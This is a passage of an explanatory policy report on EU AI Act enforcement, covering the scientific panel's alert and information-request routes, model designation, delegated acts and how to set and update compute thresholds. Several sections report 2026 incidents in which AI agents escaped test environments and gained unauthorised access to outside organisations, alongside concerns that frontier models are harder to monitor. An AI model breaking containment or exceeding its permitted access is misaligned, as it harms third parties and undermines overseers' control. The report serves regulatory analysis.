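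Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when its powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Having so few staff makes outside expertise valuable to the office, but staff would also have to divide their time between each alert and inquiries already under way.

### Designation as a possible result

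An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as carrying systemic risk even though it is below the compute threshold. The Commission bases this decision on criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users. It can amend those criteria by delegated act.

The developer of a designated model takes on the duties that already apply to models above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that these cover risk assessment and mitigation, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. Designation would normally add no duties for a model already above the threshold.

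The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the developer request a reassessment of a designation, but only after at least six months and with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model meets the classification conditions, which seems a more natural basis for designation. This should make little practical difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and so could act on either kind of alert.

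### How one third of the members can seek company documents

Panel members can't demand anything from a developer themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do so. To make this request, a rapporteur needs authorisation from one third of the members (20 of the 60), which is less support than an alert requires.

The rapporteur must show that the panel needs the documents to do its task and that the request goes no further than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the developer's interest in protecting trade secrets. If it agrees to the request, it prepares a decision for the Commission, which sends the demand to the developer.

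| Route | Support needed among 60 members | AI Office's deadline | Must the office explain a refusal? | What the panel can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 31 | Two weeks | No | A decision on whether to use enforcement powers |
| Information request | 20, with a rapporteur | Two weeks | Yes | Company documents |
| Thematic hearing | 3, if the chair agrees | None | No | Evidence from outsiders, with public conclusions |

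The lower bar makes a large difference when opinion is divided. In the earlier example, where each member has a 40% chance of finding the evidence convincing, at least 20 members would be convinced about 88% of the time. So a panel that is unlikely to agree on an alert could still obtain the evidence that might settle the question.

However, panel members can't choose the rapporteur, because the Commission or the secretariat appoints one. A group of members that wants to investigate a model on its own initiative may therefore depend on the Commission from the start.

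The other weakness is that only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents, for a limited time and through a secure channel. An alert based on those documents needs at least 28 more votes, but the implementing regulation has no procedure for showing the confidential evidence to the other 57 members. They would have to rely on what their colleagues can tell them without breaching confidentiality. These safeguards are reasonable for trade secrets, but they make a majority harder to reach when the best evidence is confidential.

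### Why an alert cannot revise a list

An alert concerns a specific model and can start enforcement against its developer, but it can't add a risk category or move a threshold. Only a delegated act can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the code of practice has its own update procedure.

An alert must name a contact at the model's provider, but a danger that comes from many developers' agents interacting has no single provider. If ten companies' models shared the same dangerous capability, the panel would apparently have to make its case for each model separately, and those alerts would not cover a model later released by an eleventh company.

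The limit also has an advantage. A concrete risk doesn't have to fit a listed category, so the Commission can respond to a new danger before anyone has revised a list. The AI Office could ask questions about a model within weeks, far sooner than anyone could add a category, though the protection would cover only that model.

The panel can influence the lists indirectly through its other tasks, which include advising on which models carry systemic risk and helping to develop methods for evaluating them. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for candidates with expertise in emerging systemic risks and compute thresholds, so the panel should be able to say when a rule has become outdated. That advice has no two-week deadline, and the Commission doesn't have to follow it.

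### Fifteen months to set up

The Commission adopted the panel's rules on 7 March 2025, opened the call for experts on 16 June and closed it on 14 September. It appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The process took 451 days, including 260 between the application deadline and the appointments.

The AI Office had no panel to advise it for the first 303 days after developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025. The delay probably didn't prevent any alerts, because Article 90, which covers the panel's alerts, is in the same section of the Act as the Commission's power to demand information. That power applied only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. The panel therefore had 62 days to organise itself before it could issue a formal alert.

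The OpenAI breach became public in July, during those 62 days. While the breach was under way, developers had legal duties in Europe and, from June, a panel of experts was in place, but Europe did not yet have a working alert procedure or the powers to enforce those duties.

### The response to the 2026 agent incidents

The Hugging Face breach tested the new arrangements. So did a set of incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

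Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies briefed the Commission on the hacks before disclosing them publicly, so the Commission did not need an alert from the panel to learn of them. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, a Commission official said that the companies would provide more information and that formal follow-up was possible.

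| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since Hugging Face reported the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers and the alert procedure begin to apply | 17 |
| By 26 August | Commission sends its first information requests under the AI Act | 41 |
| 9 October | Scientific panel holds a special meeting | 85 |
| 23 November | Panel holds its second regular meeting | 130 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation | 141 |

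The first information requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered safety and security measures and model training. Such a broad survey could show whether the problem extended beyond the companies that had disclosed incidents, but it was not an investigation of any one company.

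The panel's special meeting on 9 October dealt with loss-of-control incidents and two related technical developments, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, opened the meeting and described the requests already sent. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

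OpenAI and Anthropic had by then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The change matters because a company can decide what to leave out of a voluntary submission, whereas the AI Office sets the questions in a formal request.

The panel contributed to those questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Monitorability isn't one of the code's four specified risks, but it had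 been on the panel's agenda in October. The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel.

At the November meeting, the first that panel members attended in person, the AI Office reported on its enforcement and invited them to propose topics for future work. Members then discussed the scope of their first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, CBRN risks, and loss of control. These projects closely follow the four risks specified in the EU code. This gives the office expertise where it has rules to enforce, but makes the panel less likely to notice a danger outside the projects' topics. Members could still raise some such dangers under the socio-technical heading or through their own proposals.

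The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, may also cover some of these topics. On 16 November it discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its work, according to Uuk. The forum cannot issue qualified alerts.

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg. A spokesperson said publicly that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

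Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called for the full range of enforcement steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check figures such as training compute. Such checks would also make alerts more useful, because the panel can't easily suspect that an undeclared model is over the threshold if nobody outside the company can estimate its compute.

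### No alert or designation on record

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert or designation. It describes alerts as one of the panel's core responsibilities on its page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, but mentions none there or in its account of the November meeting.

The panel could still have sent an alert, and the AI Office could in principle have closed it without telling the public. The implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but that requirement doesn't mention alerts. A designation would be easier to detect, because the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

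The panel had little reason to issue an alert in this case because the companies had informed the Commission themselves. An alert is most valuable when the regulator doesn't know about a danger or is reluctant to act on it. The panel could also influence the inquiry by suggesting questions, which didn't require a vote of 31 members.

An alert would have set a deadline. If the panel had sent a complete alert on 2 August, the AI Office would have had to decide by 16 August whether to use its powers. Instead, the panel held its special meeting more than nine weeks after it gained the power to send alerts. Informal advice works while the office wants it. When the office doesn't, an alert still requires it to decide whether to use its enforcement powers, while an information request only requires it to decide whether to seek company documents.

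### The dispute over the research exemption

Loss of control was already among the systemic risks, so the incidents did not expose a missing category. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission named this risk when it described the new rules at the end of July. It is unclear whether the category applies to what happened, because the AI Act exempts research.

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they are placed on the market, so that developers can experiment without meeting the duties that apply to commercial products. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because both sets of incidents happened during tests.

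According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission will probably say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this view. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which can happen before training is complete. These provisions would have little effect if all of a developer's duties began at release.

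Whether the exclusion for work before market placement applies may depend on which models were involved. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If a model was already on the EU market when the test ran, the exclusion would be harder to invoke. If it was an unreleased version, the lawyers' argument is stronger, but the two sides might still disagree about when a modified version counts as a new model.

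Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which stays within the Act's scope. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Although the agents reached real systems, an accidental escape from a closed environment does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on the duty to assess risks from development.

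The lawyers' reading would be awkward because a company would have to assess the risk that people lose control of a model it sells, but not the same risk a few weeks earlier, when the model's safeguards may be weaker and its behaviour less well understood. A broad reading, however, would bring ordinary laboratory work under the regulator's supervision, which the exemption is meant to prevent. The Commission could limit that effect by acting only where a test had caused harm outside the company.

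When the OpenAI breach took place, developers already had duties, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. A company could argue that the Commission's new powers don't cover conduct before 2 August 2026. The Commission could answer that the duties already applied at the time. It could also focus on what each company has done since, which may be why it asked about changes to their safety practices.

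If the Commission opens proceedings, its decisions and any court challenge would clarify what the existing category covers. After a ruling for the companies, loss of control would remain on the EU's list, but the category would not cover the stage of development at which the 2026 incidents occurred. Parliament and the Council would then have to amend the AI Act to close the gap, because neither an alert nor a delegated act could change the Act's scope.

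## Delegated acts that amend the EU's systemic-risk criteria

Unlike a qualified alert, a delegated act can change the text of the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, let the European Commission use delegated acts to update details they expected to go out of date, including the compute threshold for systemic risk. There is no public record of the Commission using this power to change that threshold or the accompanying criteria.

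### The threshold and the criteria for designation

Article 51(3) allows the European Commission to raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and to supplement it with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and other indicators. The Commission could also add further thresholds, according to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It probably can't use this power to drop compute altogether, so a switch to company revenue, like the one New York made in March 2026, would need legislation.

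Any change must help the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is therefore meant to identify the leading models of the day, and it should change as they do. A newly noticed danger justifies changing it only if the danger shows that the threshold identifies the wrong models.

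To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. As artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the annex lists seven:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns during training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in for it such as cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
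- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a passing score, and Recital 111 provides for an overall assessment. None of the criteria mentions a harm. The reference to biological sequences comes closest, because models that process them could help someone design a pathogen.

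Article 52(4) allows the Commission to amend the annex by "specifying and updating" these criteria, while its power to amend the list of high-risk uses explicitly includes "adding" entries. This difference suggests that the Commission could set a number for the end-user criterion or name the benchmarks that count, but that a company could challenge a new criterion in court.

The limit could matter for AI agents. The UN panel argued in its first brief that the governance problem is moving from models to agents, and the fifth criterion already mentions autonomy, scalability and tools. The Commission could specify that scalability includes how many copies of a model can work together. It would have more trouble adding a criterion about a developer's internal use of a model, because the two reach criteria count registered users.

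### The list of high-risk uses

The Commission's third power is to amend Annex III, which lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. Annex III applies to AI systems with a particular purpose, whereas the systemic-risk rules apply to the underlying general-purpose models. Annex III is the only one of the three lists to which the Commission can add a danger.

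*Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets two conditions for adding a new use. The system must be intended for an area already in the annex, such as education, employment or law enforcement. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

For the second test, the Commission must consider eleven factors. Several concern the system, including its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and whether a human can override it. Others concern the people affected, such as how vulnerable they are and whether they can opt out. The Commission must also weigh how severe and how reversible the harm would be, what benefits the system brings, and how far existing law deals with the problem.

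A use can count as risky on fairly early evidence, either because it has already caused harm or because reports and documented allegations have raised significant concerns. This standard would suit new dangers well, but the first test excludes many of them. Companionship, for example, isn't one of the annex's areas, so the Commission apparently couldn't add AI companion apps as such, however strong the evidence of emotional dependence became.

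The Commission can also remove a use, but only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection. If a use poses a significant risk that is smaller than those of the listed uses, the Commission can't add it to the list, but it can't remove such a use that is already listed either. Uses on the legislature's original list are therefore likely to stay there.

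The European Commission (2025) states that it must review every year whether the list of uses in Annex III needs changes. Changes would have little effect before 2 December 2027, when the rules for those uses start to apply.

### What only Parliament and the Council can change

Article 97 lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. The list does not include Article 3, which defines systemic risk, or Article 5, which sets out the banned practices.

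The definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover most new dangers without a change. It covers significant effects on the EU market that arise from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. But the definition, as set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, a condition the Commission can't remove. This could exclude harms that less capable models cause just as easily, which may include emotional dependence.

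The Commission also can't use a delegated act to edit the four specified risks, because these are in the code of practice. The code should not update the thresholds or criteria for classifying models, according to the Commission's questions and answers. Delegated acts therefore determine which models have the heavier duties, and the code sets out which harms their developers must assess.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate only the power to amend or supplement "non-essential elements" of a law, according to *Companion legislation*, an overview by Austria's communications regulator, RTR. Parliament and the Council decide the essential elements themselves because they answer to voters and national governments. The EU's Court of Justice treats a provision as essential if it requires a political choice between conflicting interests.

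A ban is a clear example of such a choice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The legislators cited technological and social developments since the original Act, which are the kind of change that delegated acts are meant for. But they also acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and explained why the interference was justified.

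The compute threshold is a less obvious case, because it determines who has duties at all. It can count as non-essential because the legislature itself chose to impose extra duties on the most advanced models and left the Commission to find the number that identifies them. The same reasoning limits how the Commission can change the number. If the Commission set the threshold so high that no model could reach it, it would in effect repeal the presumption, and a court could annul the delegated act.

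### How a delegated act becomes law

The AI Office helps prepare the draft. Under Recital 111, it should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts on the threshold. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts from each member state before adopting the act. The Commission also normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.

Member states can discuss a draft at the AI Board. In 2026 the Board met on 20 March, 11 June, 17 September and 18 November, according to the European Commission. A draft that just misses one meeting could wait two or three months for the next, unless the Commission arranges a separate expert meeting.

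When the Commission adopts the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. Either institution can extend this period by three months, and it ends early if both tell the Commission they won't object.

Objecting to a delegated act is difficult because Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Members who are absent therefore help the act to pass, whereas absences on the scientific panel make an alert harder to send. Neither institution can amend the act, so if Parliament wants a different threshold, it can only reject the act and hope that the Commission adopts a new one.

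The power to adopt these delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either of them can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

### How long it should take

Article 97 sets only the objection period. The other figures below are estimates that assume the Commission already has its technical evidence when it starts drafting.

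| Stage | Shortest (months) | Typical (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a draft | 2 | 6 | Estimate |
| Consulting national experts and the public | 1 | 2 | Four weeks for comments, plus meetings |
| Final approval, translation and adoption | 1 | 2 | Estimate |
| Objection period | 1 | 3 | Article 97; the shorter figure assumes early clearance |
| Publication and entry into force | Under 1 | 1 | Estimate |
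| Total | About 5 | About 14 | Estimate |

If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, the typical total would rise to about 17 months. The shortest total would be about seven months if they didn't clear the act early. These totals exclude any extra time the Commission might give developers before the new rule applies.

A delegated act is typically estimated to take eight months, or about 243 days, from finished draft to entry into force. That is quick by the standards of EU legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. But a state legislature can be almost as quick, as California took 265 days to pass SB 53 after its introduction.

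The delay is a particular problem for benchmarks. At the end of 2025, the best result on the mathematics test FrontierMath was about 41%. If the Commission had started drafting a rule then, with 40% as the mark of a leading model, the rule would have entered into force around March 2027 on the typical estimate. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, so a 40% score would have stopped identifying the leaders well before the rule became law.

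The Commission could adopt a relative rule, for example one that covers any model scoring close to the current best on a set of tests. Such a rule would last longer than a fixed compute figure, but developers would find it hard to know before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors released in the meantime. A fixed compute figure avoids that problem but becomes a poorer guide to capability as methods improve.

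### The preparatory studies

The Commission can draw on technical work by its Joint Research Centre, which coordinated an international pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six external studies on 14 October 2025.

Two of the papers closely match the Commission's powers under Articles 51 and 52. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* covers how to identify the most capable models. The Commission would need such a method before it could add benchmarks to the compute threshold, and could also use one to specify the fifth criterion in Annex XIII. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* covers the annex's last two criteria, on business users and end-users. Only the business-user criterion currently includes a figure.

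Another of the six examines what safety benchmarks can contribute to evaluating systemic risks. This differs from measuring capability, because a very capable model may not be equally dangerous in every area. The collection also includes a study of compute thresholds.

According to the Joint Research Centre, the work behind the studies informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on who has duties under the general-purpose AI rules. The Commission can issue guidelines faster than a delegated act because Parliament and the Council can't veto them, but guidelines can't change the threshold or the annex. By 5 December 2026, 417 days had passed since the studies came out, about as long as an entire delegated act is typically estimated to take.

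### A priority without a proposal

The Commission seemed close to acting in the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article from the news service MLex, reported that the Commission planned to tell member states on 18 September how it would update the threshold. The AI Board didn't meet that day and next met on 24 October.

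Supporters of an update had different aims. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also favoured revising the threshold, and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the classification. Article 52 of the Act already provides a narrow version of this by allowing a developer to argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition for classification. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough substantiated.

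In early February 2026, the Commission listed its priorities for the year in an internal note seen by MLex. Procedural rules for enforcing the general-purpose AI duties came first, and the list also included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised", but it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

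That order made some sense. The threshold affects every developer near it, while the Annex XIII criteria matter only when the Commission designates a particular model, and it has not announced any designation. The criteria are also open-ended enough to use as they stand. But a review is a weaker commitment than an amendment, and two months later the Commission still hadn't promised to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers by then expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

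The official text shows no change since. The European Commission's version of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Its version of Article 52 still refers to the criteria in Annex XIII and includes the same power to update them. A delegated act adopted after July could still be in its objection period, but Marcelin's timeline of the AI Act's implementation, updated on 21 October, lists no such act. No proposal on either the threshold or the criteria had become public by early December.

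The threshold revision had been pending for 493 days, counting from Bertuzzi's report of 30 July 2025. The true lag is longer, because governments and experts were already calling for a change when the report appeared.

In 2025 the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules because it could amend the threshold by itself through a delegated act. Delegated acts are supposed to be faster than legislation, but Parliament and the Council finished the AI part of that simplification in July 2026, before the Commission had published a draft act on the threshold.

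### Whether the Commission should have this power

The main argument for delegation is speed. The European Commission describes the AI Act as "easy and quick to adapt" and gives delegated acts as one of the reasons. If every new threshold required a full legislative procedure, the threshold in force would nearly always be several years old. Reopening the law to change one threshold would also invite amendments to the rest of it.

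Another argument for delegation is that the Commission has more expert help than most members of Parliament. Choosing a threshold requires estimating how much compute developers use, how efficient their methods are, and which tests predict dangerous capabilities. The Commission can ask the AI Office, the Joint Research Centre and the scientific panel about these questions. This advantage is limited, though, because the AI Office's small evaluation unit has to investigate models as well as study thresholds.

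Setting the threshold by delegated act is open to an accountability objection because the number is partly a political choice. Raising it tenfold would free some companies from expensive duties and leave the public with less information about their models. Technical evidence can establish which models would be affected, but it can't determine how much protection is worth giving up for the savings. In 2025, France and Germany openly based their position on the burden on companies. If the Commission changes the threshold, Parliament and the Council can only veto the change, which requires large majorities.

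This objection would be stronger if the Commission had been adopting controversial acts. In an undated overview, RTR lists ten delegated powers under the original Act and describes all of them as unused. The more pressing problem has been inaction. Neither a veto nor revoking the power would help with that, since revocation would leave legislation as the only way to amend the criteria.

The Act gives the Commission considerable freedom to wait, because Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts only "when necessary" and sets no deadline. Workload makes waiting more likely, since officials with too much to do will usually start with the measures that are legally due. A count by artificialintelligenceact.eu found 39 pieces of secondary legislation to produce under the original Act, including eight delegated acts, and some had fixed deadlines.

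Parliament and the Council have imposed a stricter duty on the Commission elsewhere. Their 2026 amending regulation gave it a new power to limit overlapping requirements for AI in regulated products through delegated acts, and required it to adopt those acts by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They left Article 51(3) without a deadline, even though the threshold was by then widely considered out of date.

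A deadline makes the duty much easier to enforce in court. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled in favour of Sweden after the Commission failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by the legal deadline. A government bringing a similar case over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change was necessary. The Commission could reply that it was still studying the question, and judges would be reluctant to decide a technical dispute about compute.

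The Commission can cite developers' need for predictable rules as a reason to wait before changing the threshold. It could keep the rules predictable and still explain its reasoning, for example by publishing a yearly decision, with reasons, on whether the threshold remains right, but Article 51 does not require this. Article 97 requires a report on the use of the delegated powers nine months before the five-year term ends, which makes the first one due around the beginning of November 2028.

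## Deciding when and how far to move a compute threshold

The Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Act contains no formula for choosing a new number. One reason to raise the threshold is that developers use more compute for their largest models every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including many well behind the leaders. But better algorithms and training data also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, since a model below it can eventually match one that was above it.

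Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. They estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. They believe that efficiency improved more slowly, but they aren't sure, because testing algorithms at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive.

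They also mention two reasons for a higher threshold that have little to do with engineering. Society can adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models to defend against its misuse, and a regulator has only enough staff to assess a limited number of models.

### The purpose determines the number

A threshold can follow the leading models as they grow, or it can stay at a fixed level of capability. Each purpose has its own formula:

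threshold that keeps pace with the frontier = 10^25 × g^t

threshold that holds capability constant = 10^25 ÷ a^t

Here g is the yearly growth in the largest training runs, a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and t is the number of years. The table uses 4.5 for g, the middle of the study's range, and an assumed value of 3 for a.

| Time from start | Keeps pace with the frontier | Holds capability constant | Gap |
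|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.7-fold |
| 1 year | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13.5-fold |
| 2 years | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 182-fold |

After two years the two answers differ by a factor of about 180, so a regulator has to decide what the threshold is for before setting its value. More precise estimates of g and a wouldn't remove the need for that choice, because even if efficiency improved only twofold a year, the gap after two years would still be 81-fold.

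The AI Act's definition suggests that the threshold should keep pace with the frontier. This helps regulators see new dangers early, because they are likely to appear first in the largest models. A rising threshold works less well for known dangers. For example, if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, then two years later, on the assumptions above, another developer could build an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute. A threshold that had risen to 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not cover it.

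Lowering the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover two-year-old models trained with, say, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which used less efficient methods and never had the capability in question. The regulator could exclude them by adding a condition about when a model was developed, but that would complicate the rule. Erben and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other means to deal with dangerous models trained with less compute. The obvious way to do so in the EU is to designate those models.

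### Three ways to update it

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also compare three ways of keeping the threshold up to date.

One option is to link the threshold automatically to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run. This needs no committee, but a developer planning a model can't be sure where the threshold will be when training ends. It would also give the leading companies some control over the threshold, since a company could announce a huge run to lift it above its own smaller models, or conceal one to keep rivals covered. Using the trend across several leading models instead of the single largest run would make this harder. Neither version accounts for better algorithms.

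With fixed reviews, the regulator would reconsider the threshold at set intervals after consulting industry and technical experts. It would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about efficiency. Developers would know when changes could come, but they could also time their training runs around the reviews. After a sudden breakthrough, the regulator might have to wait months for the next review.

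The third method is ongoing assessment by an expert body, which could respond at any time and would build up knowledge that an occasional committee would lack. This method needs permanent staff, and developers might face heavier duties for a model at short notice. Companies could still try to influence the experts by choosing what to disclose and when.

The study's main text leans towards ongoing assessment, while its summary recommends reviews twice a year, with extra ones if something important happens. The two are compatible if experts monitor the evidence continuously and the threshold normally changes only on fixed dates. Developers would then have some certainty, and the regulator would not start from nothing at each review.

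The EU's procedure, however, is too slow for half-yearly reviews. A delegated act typically takes about 14 months from the start of drafting, on the previous section's estimates, so two more reviews would take place before the first change applied. Frontier compute would have grown almost sixfold in that time. The Commission could avoid repeating the procedure by putting a formula into a single delegated act, if the courts accepted that the Act allows it. Only the automatic method fits that approach easily, but it is the method that ignores efficiency.

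### Why a six-month review must allow for a doubling

At 4.5-fold growth a year, frontier compute grows about 2.1-fold in six months (the square root of 4.5). A threshold that is right at one review will therefore be too low by the next.

Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and the regulator wants the threshold to be a tenth of the largest run. A threshold of 10^26 would be right at first, but six months later the largest run would have reached about 2.1 × 10^27, and the threshold would be only a twenty-first of it. A threshold of 2.1 × 10^26 would be a tenth of the largest run after six months, but in the early months it would miss models between 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^26 that the regulator wanted to cover. A compromise of about 1.5 × 10^26 would start somewhat too high and end somewhat too low.

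Longer intervals between reviews require much larger allowances, about 4.5-fold for a yearly review and 20-fold for one every two years. With a 20-fold allowance, a regulator aiming for a tenth of the largest run's compute would have to start with a threshold at twice the compute of any existing model.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds. Training runs typically take two to six months, so a developer about to start one could see roughly where the threshold would be when the run ends. Regulators could still depart from the projections after an unexpected breakthrough.

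### Counting the operations

Any of these methods depends on knowing how much compute a model used. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The second formula has a factor of six because training makes two passes through the model for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes about four.

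Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the formulas work. For its 405 billion parameters, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta trained the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, which is plausible, the first formula gives the same total after about 67 days. A more detailed calculation gives a slightly higher total of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

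The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, a difference that matters only for models near the threshold. Frontier compute grows by that much in about six months, so for those models the choice of method could matter as much as a whole review.

A regulator can also raise or lower the effective threshold by changing which computation counts towards it. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and then refine it in a stage called post-training. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 20% of its compute in post-training. If a regulator excluded that stage, a similar model could use 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in total before reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If post-training grew to half of the total, the same exclusion would double the effective threshold. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, unless there is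 a clear reason to exclude it.

### A forecast from 25 models to 2,007

The study also predicted how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Its lowest estimate across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 was 25 models, and its highest was 2,007.

This range is too wide for planning. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit would have more than one person per model if there were 25 models, but about 56 models per person if there were 2,007. Observers expected tens of models in spring 2026, which is much closer to the bottom of the range.

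The uncertainty is a good reason to choose the number of models first and derive the threshold from it. If the AI Office can assess 20 models properly, it can rank known models by compute and set the threshold just below the compute of the twentieth. However, the number of dangerous models isn't tied to the number of staff. If 40 models pose a serious risk, a threshold designed around 20 would hide the shortage of assessors.

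### Testing the rules against 2026

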